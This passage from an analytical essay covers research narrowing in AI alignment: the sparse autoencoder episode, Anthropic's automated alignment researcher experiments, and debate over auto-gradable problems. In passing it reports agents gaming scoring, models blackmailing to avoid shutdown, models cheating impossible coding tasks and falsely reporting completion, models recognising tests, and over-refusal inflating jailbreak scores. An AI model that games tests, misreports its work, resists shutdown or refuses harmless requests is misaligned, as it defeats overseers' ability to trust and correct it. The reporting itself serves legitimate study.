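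Researchers still release and recommend SAEs. Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, the same month its interpretability team published its account of what had gone wrong. The team continues to recommend SAEs for finding unexpected things inside a model, such as signs that it distinguishes people it knows facts about from those it doesn't. Chanin still described them as a core tool in 2026. Newcomers that year had more free SAEs to work with than at the height of enthusiasm for them. If tools steer research, they can keep doing so after people stop believing in the reasons for building them.

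### Two readings of the same dates

A follower of Kuhn can point out that the correction came quickly. Seventeen months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the DeepMind post, whereas astronomers waited 60 years for an explanation of the moon's orbit. Shared tools helped. All three tests, including AxBench, used Gemma Scope SAEs, and AxBench appeared five months after Google released them. People who had built the tools ran two of the three tests and published results that reflected badly on their own work. Detailed work on SAEs also produced some of the evidence against them, such as feature absorption, which nobody would have noticed without training many SAEs and studying them closely.

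Feyerabend would notice that the decisive evidence came from comparing SAEs with methods developed independently of them. SAEs kept improving through 2024 by the measure that SAE researchers used among themselves, and looked weak only when compared with probes, prompts and difference-in-means. Researchers had been using probes since at least 2016, and these methods were still available because other people had kept using them. This supports a narrower conclusion than either side usually draws, that concentrating on one method did little harm to the field's ability to correct itself as long as some researchers kept using the alternatives.

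Critics argue that researchers should have run the comparisons before the surge. The three tests needed SAEs for open models, and labelled texts that researchers could mostly generate easily or find in existing datasets. When researchers committed to SAEs in early 2024, they had recognisable features from a small model, a plausible theory and one or two favourable comparisons. That was enough to justify a few teams working on SAEs, but it seems too little to justify most of a field's attention, especially since Casper and others were saying so at the time.

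Nobody has added up what the surge cost, but the cost of computing for the first Gemma Scope can be roughly estimated. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and Google used more than a fifth as many for Gemma Scope, or at least 6 × 10²². A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 170,000 hours, which would cost between $200,000 and $330,000 at cloud prices of $1.20 to $2 an hour. For $200,000, Wu and colleagues could have bought example texts for more than 20 million concepts, though someone would have had to think of the concepts first. Salaries must have cost far more than the computing, because DeepMind's team alone spent much of 2024 on SAEs. But some of the researchers would not have worked on interpretability at all without SAEs, and their skills carried over to probes and steering.

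### What would decide between the readings

The critics' claim depends on whether an earlier test would have given the right answer. Researchers could still check this by training SAEs on models available in 2023, such as GPT-2 XL, and running an AxBench-style comparison with hundreds of concepts. If SAEs lose there too, the field could have known by early 2024, about a year sooner than it did. If they do well on small models and lose only on larger ones, an early test would have encouraged the surge, and it would be unreasonable to blame the people who committed to SAEs for skipping it.

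It is harder to judge whether the DeepMind team has done better since it changed course. The team itself says that models have become much more interesting to study, because they now show behaviour such as recognising when they are being tested. Any improvement in its results could therefore come from the new models rather than the new approach.

The three tests did not examine whether SAEs are worth the effort for discovery. An experiment on this could build on earlier work in which researchers at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to identify it. Someone could repeat this with many different planted faults, giving some teams SAEs and others only probes, prompts and a way to search the training data, with the same number of hours for each team. If the teams with SAEs reliably found faults that the others missed, the work of 2024 would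 have produced something that simpler methods could not replace. If they did no better, the critics would be right that the field had put its effort into a general tool without checking whether it needed one. The experiment would need more than a handful of planted faults, since SAEs have already done well in single examples where the results did not hold up across hundreds.

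## Experiments on convergence with automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which researchers set several teams of automated alignment researchers (AARs) to work on the same problem from different starting points and compared the results, which nobody can do with a human field. AARs are AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments. In the April study, a team did much better when its members started in different directions, but in the August study, more varied teams did no better.

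### Nine agents with different starting points

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A small, weak model teaches a larger one, and the aim is for the larger model to do much better than its teacher. This stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher, with half a billion parameters, and the student, with four billion, had to judge which of two chat replies was better.

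The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a training method closes:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy that the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.23. In the real experiment, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and got a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, a PGR of 0.97 would mean that the student is right 79.4% of the time.

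The comparison between people and agents favored the agents. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked a combined 800 hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them much the same advantage as the man who beat a test with random answers.

The comparison between two teams of agents is more informative about narrowing. Each agent worked separately but could read the others' findings on a shared forum and download their code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The second team got no such directions, improved more slowly, and finished at a little under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

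Wen and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' ideas were. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families of method, such as data filtering, distillation and self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions). Idea entropy is a measure in bits of how evenly the agents are spread over these families:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Each p is the share of agents working in one family. If nine agents work in nine families, every p is 1/9, and H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven agents crowd into one family and the other two have a family each, the result is

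(7/9) log₂(9/7) + (2/9) log₂ 9 ≈ 0.282 + 0.704 ≈ 0.99 bits

Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally popular families that would produce the same entropy. This number is nine for the even spread and about two for the 7-1-1 split.

The entropy of the team without assigned directions soon fell as its agents converged on self-training and a few other families of methods. Wen and colleagues call this "entropy collapse". Assigning directions largely prevented it.

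This is the most direct experimental evidence so far that narrowing can hold alignment research back. But there was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck. The directions may also have contained useful hints, which would have helped the agents even if they had all received the same ones.

The agents also made progress in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Five of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe rest on different principles, and their PGRs range from 0.62 to 0.93. One trains first on the examples the weak teacher is most confident about. Another keeps only the examples whose labels fit the way the strong model groups similar texts. If the researchers had funded only the directions they expected to work, they would have missed some that did far better than the researchers' own baselines.

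Notes from the study's development suggest that the kind of guidance also matters. When Wen and colleagues made the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to writing code to full training, the agents did worse than with no prescribed workflow. The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but most fell into a few families, including self-training, and results were much worse. The researchers didn't test either finding at full scale, but both count against giving newcomers a detailed recipe, at least when the newcomers are AI agents.

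### How far the April methods carried over

Because the agents had seen so many scores on the chat data, Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and computer code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline for code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

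Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which replies people found helpful. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top ideas and give it a PGR of 0.78. The gain on Sonnet 4 was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They attribute the small gain to how they extracted the model's own preferences, which was to ask for a single-letter answer. They also say that agents tend to find ideas that exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

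The varied team's advantage is therefore established only for the chat task. Wen and colleagues didn't report whether the other team's methods carried over better or worse.

### Ten failures and one combined score

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was broader. It gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, including sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception and power seeking. A team of five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Every method had to train a small open model in about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all. A revised version makes a narrower claim in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

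Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score of 1 that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. Suppose a method closes 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is about 35%, but the geometric mean is 21.5%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent can't do well by making progress only on the easiest one.

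To be admitted, a benchmark had to meet three numerical rules for the model in question:

- The untrained model had to score below 0.9, so that there was room to improve.
- It had to score above 0.05, because a score near zero might mean that the model lacked some basic ability.
- The benchmark needed at least 25 separately graded samples, to limit the effect of chance.

With only 25 yes-or-no samples and a score near 50%, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. The benchmarks averaged around 200 samples, which gives a margin of about seven points. Chen and colleagues also read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before including it.

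The first rule can exclude tests for rare faults that matter for safety. A model that did something terrible in one conversation out of 100 would score 0.99 on a test made of such conversations, so the researchers would have to leave that test out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't work on faults that are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

The share of the gap that the best method closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but this check was lenient. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, and each drop was small enough to pass as noise. In both studies,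 some agents tried to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught.

### Convergence on the published method

For each fault, the agents mostly used one training method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself, a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to make a better answer more likely and a worse one less likely.

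Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, was the main method in 56% of the 1,601 proposals, and preference optimization was the main method in 28%. These totals don't show most of the convergence. Agents working on different faults chose different methods, so the proposals look more varied as a whole than they do for any one fault.

Chen and colleagues say the dominant literature drove the agents' choices. Before each run, four other agents wrote a survey of published methods, which all five agents on the research team could read. This explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it by giving some teams a different survey. The agents did change methods for jailbreaks and for concealing uncertainty, switching from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization about halfway through, once it scored better. Kuhn's defenders would expect a narrow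 community with a clear measure of success to correct itself like this.

Chen and colleagues also tested how restricting agents' techniques affected their results, using three extra teams working on sycophancy. A team limited to supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap, although it could create any training data it liked and proposed more methods than any other team. A team limited to supervised fine-tuning on public data closed 6.0%. The unrestricted team closed 26.4%. A third restricted team, which had the first team's options plus a form of self-distillation, closed 18.7%, and 84% of its acceptable methods used self-distillation.

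The experiment had only one run of each kind, on one fault, so the exact figures could easily change. But the gap between 4.5% and 18.7% suggests that a limited set of tools can cap progress however hard researchers search within it. Adding one tool also changed what nearly all the agents did, which is the effect that critics attribute to popular libraries, though in this case the agents were right to converge on the new tool.

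### Varied ideas did not raise the score

Chen and colleagues report that the agents' scores did not correlate with how broadly they explored. They sorted the methods for each fault into seven to ten families and calculated idea entropy over a moving window of 41 methods, scaled from 0 to 1 by dividing by the maximum possible for that number of families. Averaged over the ten faults, the scaled entropy stayed near 0.5 and drifted down slightly, while the best score kept rising.

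This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The best score so far can't fall, so it will rise during a run whether or not variety helps. Testing whether variety helps would require comparing teams that differ in variety and little else.

Almost any search makes most of its gains early, so early gains may not show that exploration made a run productive. Chen and colleagues say that the productive part of a run is its exploratory phase, and teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. But if 160 methods got random scores between 0 and 100, the best of the first 40 would average 97.6 and the best of all 160 would average 99.4, even with no exploration strategy.

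One controlled comparison of variety, on jailbreaks, used teams of five agents. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one human idea that all five agents shared, and seven with a different human idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for those that shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, about the value when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family. The groups' scores were too close to tell apart, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

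Chen and colleagues also tried forcing the agents to be original. In two extra runs, a second model searched the literature and rejected any idea it rated 60 or lower out of 100 for surprise. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the benchmarks, the more original search did better for sycophancy and about equally well for power seeking. In simulated conversations run with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the more original method was much safer than the ordinary one for power seeking, but for sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training.

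### Varied tests mattered more

The clearest result in the August study is about the variety of tests rather than the variety of ideas. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, and saw its score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team never saw, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where the trained model did worse than before.

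Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents, each team working with a different benchmark, proposed 1,188 methods in total. The table shows how much of the gap a typical agent's best method closed on its own team's benchmark.

| Benchmark the team worked on | Share of the gap closed on it | Average change in score on the tests the team never saw |
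|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |

The last column is for each team's single winning method. These teams had more agents than those in the main experiment and tried many methods, but their single score did not measure whether a method worked elsewhere. Part of the problem was that a model can resist jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything. On StrongREJECT, the methods the researchers rejected because the resulting models refused too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 43.1%.

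This fits the warning from Bowkis and colleagues that findings based on the same proxy tend to have correlated errors. Researchers in an alignment subfield that relies on one benchmark could be misled however many ideas they try.

Higher benchmark scores also stopped bringing much safer behaviour after a point. For two faults, Chen and colleagues used Petri, which gives worse behaviour a higher score, to audit methods from different places in the ranking. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method made most of the improvement, and the winner improved on it by only 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues audited just four methods per fault and say they can't yet tell whether the gains level off. If the gains do level off, the late part of a run, when agents refine a single method, mostly raises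 the benchmark score without making the model much safer.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Chen's team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

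For each of the seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues report that the best human idea closed 10% of the gap for jailbreaks and 12% for sycophancy, while the agents' best methods closed 67% and 26%. For three of the faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. Human ideas did best on deception, but Anthropic says the agents' best method was still 20% better than the best human proposal.

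The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could adjust a method after every score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores for each fault, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The experiment shows that repeated trial and error with a reliable score beats a single careful proposal, and this would probably also be true if people did both.

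The human ideas are better evidence about narrowing when the agents use them. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own in another 30, and both groups reached similar scores. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method also shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. People and agents who have read the same literature may simply come up with similar ideas.

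### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The April result and the August experiment with jailbreaks differ in several ways that could explain why variety helped in only one of them.

| | April, weak-to-strong supervision | August, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents' starting points differed | Vague directions | Specific human ideas |
| What all the agents began with | Code for earlier methods | A survey of published methods |
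| Whether the variety lasted | Largely | Gone within about 20 methods |
| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |
| Effect of variety on the score | Large gain | None detected |

The most likely explanation is that the variety lasted in April but not in August. Chen and colleagues told the agents to begin with the human idea but left them free to drop it for something better, and most teams soon converged. Their experiment shows that a varied start doesn't help if everyone then moves to the same method. This agrees with Zollman's models, in which variety has to last to be useful. The experiment can't show what five agents would have found if they had stayed apart for longer.

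Detailed ideas written in advance did not help in the August study and did harm in the April study's development runs. A vague direction, by contrast, lets an agent work out its own method and change it as results come in.

How well published methods already address a problem may also matter. In April the best published methods recovered only 23% of the gap, so the agents had to look elsewhere. In August the agents began with published methods designed for the faults they were working on. Pöyhönen's finding that diversity helps only on hard problems would then predict both results. This explanation is less convincing for sycophancy, where three quarters of the gap remained.

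The April difference may also be partly luck, because there was only one team of each kind. When Chen and colleagues repeated runs under the same conditions, the results differed more from run to run than they had between versions of their system.

Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the April experiment with several teams per condition and adding a third condition, in which every agent gets the full list of directions but no assignment. If those teams did as well as the directed ones, the hints rather than the variety would explain the directed teams' results. Running seven teams in each of the three conditions would cost about $378,000 at April's prices.

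### Evidence from outside Anthropic

No outside group seems to have repeated either study yet, although Anthropic has released the code for both. The closest related experiment is in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), where agents tried to improve a model's training. The researchers measured the variety of ideas as an effective number of clusters, calculated from entropy in the same way that the 7-1-1 split converts to about two families. A single general-purpose agent produced 39.3 effective clusters, ten agents with identical instructions produced 41.1, and agents with specialist roles produced 74.1. Giving agents different roles increased variety much more than adding agents did, which agrees with Wen and colleagues.

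Sharing results can make agents converge. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 experiments run by agents with a common leaderboard, entropy fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents converged on one pretrained model. It later rose to about 3.8, after rules reserving some effort for other options pushed them to explore again. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) links a similar loss of variety in written research proposals to how the agents interact. But when Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from one sycophancy run, the score dropped from 23.3% to 17.1%. That was a single run, but it suggests that agents also lose something when they can't build on each other's work.

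There is also outside evidence against the August finding that variety and scores are unrelated. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites 2025 work by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Diversity may not have caused the better results, since a more capable agent might both have more diverse ideas and do better.

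### What agents can show about human fields

Agents can show that a community can converge without careers, grants or reviewers. The automated alignment researchers (AARs) had none of these, yet nearly all of them used the same method for sycophancy. They also leave a record of every failed attempt, which publication data on human science lacks.

These experiments are a poor guide to how strongly people converge. The agents in a team were copies of one model, so a team resembled a group of researchers with the same education and similar habits. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that language models' ideas cluster in narrow regions, and suggests that this may be a structural property of current models that adding agents won't fix. In an experiment on product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people working without AI still had the most diverse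 ideas. An agent told to make its ideas bolder produced much less varied ones.

Agents also seem to prefer familiar methods even when these don't suit the problem. *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether agents can match published results in the natural sciences. In 41.4% of runs they turned the task into ordinary supervised prediction, and they matched the published result only 32.2% of the time. Methods closer to the scientific structure of the task tended to work better. A human field would probably converge more slowly than a team of AARs and would include more people who know other approaches.

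The researchers also chose the problem and the benchmarks, so the experiments could reveal a narrowing of methods but not of problems. They don't address whether such work displaces problems that nobody can score. The agents couldn't reject a bad measure either. Google DeepMind's team eventually decided that reconstruction was the wrong thing to improve, but the agents that had only one jailbreak benchmark had to keep raising its score. Chen and colleagues discovered the problem by testing the winners on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

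## Whether problems that can be graded automatically crowd out the others

The agents in Anthropic's experiments could work only on problems that someone had already made auto-gradable, meaning that a program or a model can measure progress on them without an expert's judgement. Many alignment questions can't be graded this way, such as which dangers researchers have failed to imagine, or how much a good test result reveals about a more capable successor. If agents make gradable research much cheaper, people may stop working on the rest. Critics made a similar complaint before agents could do research, when some problems were attractive only because they gave quick results.

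### Alice, Bob and Carol

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes how a field could drift toward easy problems without anyone intending it. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice studies how to get an AI to report what it knows even when something has fooled the people overseeing it. Bob studies debate, in which AIs argue with each other to help a person judge a question too hard for her alone. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

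Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on a problem because it is tractable rather than because it matters. The term comes from the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. But Wentworth concedes that under his model the easy problems could still be the right ones. Selection would fill the field with people working on easy problems whether or not that work was valuable, so their number doesn't show whether it is.

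Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, which is harder to test. In his example, Carol works on Alice's problem and notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Its errors would then go undetected, so nobody could improve it by trial and error. She thinks for a few seconds about how to work without reliable feedback, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, such as that future AIs will solve the hard part. Wentworth thinks that if someone refuted this justification, she would quickly find another. However, a researcher with good reasons to choose the easier problem would also have an answer ready, so Carol's behaviour doesn't show whether she is rationalising.

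Companies may select ideas in much the same way. In Wentworth's example, a chief executive wants to win the race to build very capable AI and asks two safety thinkers for advice. One believes alignment is too difficult to solve while racing. The other's view can be stretched to allow a race, and it becomes the company's official position.

*What just happened?*, a history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a real case that looks similar. OpenAI's WebGPT project aimed to let language models browse the internet. As the writer remembers it, the project's leader argued that this counted as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined, and ChatGPT later inherited much of the project's code. This is one participant's recollection, and a flexible argument about impact attracted the researchers,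 rather than an automatic score. Still, it suggests that people who want to do safety work can be drawn into projects that a company wants anyway.

### The case for working where there is light

Other researchers disputed Wentworth's description of the field more than his mechanism. One reviewer on the forum where he published the post wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization of tractable problems. For example, solving Alice's problem might be worth ten times as much as solving Bob's, but a year of work might have a 2% chance of solving hers and a 50% chance of solving his. A year on Bob's problem would then have 2.5 times the expected value of a year on Alice's, and she would be right to switch.

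The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on Alice's 2% chance of success. If her chance were 6%, her year would be worth 0.6 and she should stay. But a few months without progress would hardly help her tell which chance she had, because she would fail in 98 years out of 100 at 2% and in 94 at 6%. The reviewer's principle is right, but researchers who apply it to very hard problems have little evidence about their chances.

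The same reviewer cites Leo Gao, another researcher, who pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. By that standard, alignment research would be normal, which weakens the claim that the field has failed. But the few who do good work still need funding. If funders judge by visible results, the people whose work takes longest to show results are the most likely to lose their grants.

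Wentworth assumed, without arguing for it, that most researchers are streetlighting. He said he was not trying to convince people who disagree, and linked to earlier posts instead. The reviewer thought those posts did not explain his view well enough, and that he had got several checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in one training programme. Even participants in ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised, were divided, and one complained that he had not made the effort to understand the work he was criticising. His low opinion of most alignment research is therefore an informed preference for theory rather than a finding.

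A more favourable reviewer found the description of streetlighting insightful but disagreed about the remedy. The reviewer thought people with well-developed research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem. This is close to Kuhn's defence of puzzles that don't matter to anybody. It is also a reason to worry about automatic grading in particular, since people who follow their curiosity need to be free to work on problems that have no score yet.

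### Fewer people or a smaller share

Wentworth's model can lead to two outcomes. In the first, problems that nobody can grade are crowded out, meaning fewer people work on them than otherwise would have. In the second, at least as many people work on them, but gradable research grows faster. The share of researchers on ungraded problems falls in both cases, so a falling share can't show whether crowding out has happened.

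An invented example shows the difference. Each year, 40 newcomers start on hard problems like Alice's and 40 on gradable ones like Bob's. Each year, 20% of those on hard problems have enough results to get their funding renewed, compared with 80% of those on gradable problems. In one version there is money for everyone who qualifies, while in the other there are only 80 posts, and half the newcomers who fill vacancies work on hard problems and half on gradable ones. In both versions, nobody changes her mind about which problems matter.

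| | At the start | Long run, money for everyone who qualifies | Long run, 80 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on hard problems | 40 | 50 | 16 |
| People on gradable problems | 40 | 200 | 64 |
| Share on hard problems | 50% | 20% | 20% |

With unlimited money, the number of people working on hard problems rises, but with 80 posts it falls by more than half. Whether selection crowds out hard problems therefore depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same posts. The rise of neural networks after 2012 was uneven growth, because work on other methods held steady in Koch and Peterson's counts. Alice left for technical governance, which also has few automatic scores, so her move was not a loss to ungraded work as a whole.

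### How much of alignment research can be graded

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research tries to improve a precise quantity, such as a model's error in predicting text or how often it flatters its users. Experimental research usually has no such number, so people ask whether an experiment was well run, how to interpret it and what to try next. Carlsmith calls this "normal science", by which he means ordinary experimental science, not Kuhn's work within a paradigm. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy. His examples in alignment include working out how an AI might become dangerous and proposing methods that nobody can test yet.

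Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging experimental science and a weak one of judging conceptual work. Since much alignment research is experimental, he is fairly optimistic about automating a lot of it. Open-ended experiments to find out what a model is doing can't be graded automatically, although experts can judge the results quite well. Like conceptual work, such experiments could therefore lose researchers to the "number go up" kind.

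Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear criteria for success fuzzy, and separate those that are easy to supervise from those that are hard. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is easy to supervise, because people are reliably right even if they can't state the rule. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed, so experts can agree and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research as one of these hard tasks, so asking a panel of experts whether gradable problems are getting too much attention may not produce a reliable answer.

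Even research that seems gradable contains ungraded choices. An agent that tests models for bad behaviour has to decide what behaviour to look for, what situation to set up and how to read the result. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which might show the model that it is being tested. The model would then behave well and appear safe, so a score would not reveal the mistake.

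Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he lists areas where researchers can already measure progress. They use the performance gap recovered for scalable oversight and weak-to-strong supervision, and automated audits like Petri's for the alignment of released models. They use automated attacks to test control, which tries to limit the harm an untrustworthy AI could do. He thinks researchers could probably extend this to other areas by writing a rubric, having agents optimize for it, and revising it until it is hard enough to cheat.

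Leike can point to results. According to Anthropic's audits, each of three generations of Claude in 2025 was more aligned than the last. In one test, earlier models had been willing to do harm, such as blackmailing people, to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made extra training data, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Someone working that year on a problem that couldn't be graded automatically would have had no comparable success to report. Leike calls automated auditing "very imperfect" but the best measure available.

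But the measures he lists depend on people knowing the answer or recognising a good one. Researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered only for questions whose answers they already have. Leike accepts that this will become a problem. He says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. With superhuman models, he says, the work would be like improving a score by repeated trial on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

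He also admits that his team made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although its research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model reason can't improve its performance on them. If he is right, the lack of progress is due more to the available tasks than to the methods. It also shows a difficulty with extending measurement step by step, because the tasks people already have labels for may be unlike the ones they need a method for.

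Rubrics have a similar limit, because someone has to know what good work looks like before writing one. A rubric for finding unknown dangers would mostly reward finding dangers like the known ones. Agents also look for shortcuts when honest work fails. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. Researchers could notice the cheating because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they would not know this about a research problem that may or may not have a solution.

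Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test judgement on harder questions. Researchers could use questions that an expert can settle but a non-expert can't, and see whether a new method helps the non-expert answer them. They could also use completed research projects that an agent has never seen and compare its decisions with what happened. With these tests, researchers could score some of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, but only where somebody eventually finds out the answer.

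### When gradable research becomes cheap

Agents strengthen the selection in Wentworth's story because they help Bob more than Alice. In the example above, suppose agents raise the renewal rate for gradable work from 80% to 95% and leave the rate for hard problems at 20%. If the number of posts is fixed at 80, the long-run number of people on hard problems drops from 16 to about five. If everyone who qualifies is funded, the number on hard problems stays at 50 while the number on gradable problems rises to 800.

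Agents might instead do so much of the gradable work that people move to the rest. In April, Anthropic put the cost of its agents at $22 an hour, including training the models they tested. Suppose a funder with $1.1 million pays $110 for an hour of human research, an invented figure, and buys 6,000 hours of gradable research and 4,000 hours of other research. If agents can do the gradable research equally well in the same number of hours, it will cost $132,000 instead of $660,000. The funder can spend the saving on another 4,800 hours of human work on the other research, more than doubling the time spent on it.

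But the funder could also move the other $440,000 to gradable research, reasoning that a dollar now buys five times as many hours of it as before. That would buy 20,000 more agent hours and leave nobody on ungraded problems. The choice depends on how quickly extra gradable research stops being useful and whether the funder notices. The agents in the August study made most of their gains early in each run, which is a reason to expect the usefulness to fall quickly. A funder that went by the number of publications would not see the drop.

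Leike gives a reason to think that people will be needed for less than the critics suppose. He says that decisions that depend on research taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his field spends on research. If the models lack taste, they can try many things, let people filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting results many times. But if such decisions take 10% of a project's time and the other 90% becomes ten times faster, the project takes 19% as long as before, and the decisions account for more than half of that time. So even on favourable assumptions, judgement soon becomes the main constraint, and there would be a strong reason to hire people for it.

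The time a decision takes is also a poor measure of how much it matters. A researcher may choose a problem in an afternoon and then spend six months on it. If agents do that work in a week, she will choose problems more often, and a bias toward those with a ready-made score will affect many more projects. Filtering the results doesn't correct this bias, because it can't add the projects nobody started.

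*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* states that its results apply to tasks that researchers can measure with public benchmarks or auditing tools, and may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Before agents can work on an unknown failure, somebody has to notice it, describe it and build a test for it. People had already done this for every fault in the study.

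Carlsmith thinks the two kinds of work can support each other. Large numbers of AI agents running experiments could test methods for supervising AI, improve interpretability and study how models behave outside their training conditions. People could then use the improved methods to judge conceptual work by AI. He is cautiously optimistic that this can begin without major conceptual advances. He also points out that ideas can move from one kind to the other, as research on deceptive models did when models became capable enough to experiment on. The plan makes heavy investment in gradable problems reasonable for a while, provided that somebody later checks whether the methods work on problems that have no score. Carlsmith acknowledges that this check is difficult, because people agree less about what good work is in fields like philosophy or forecasting.

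### Progress that could shorten the time available

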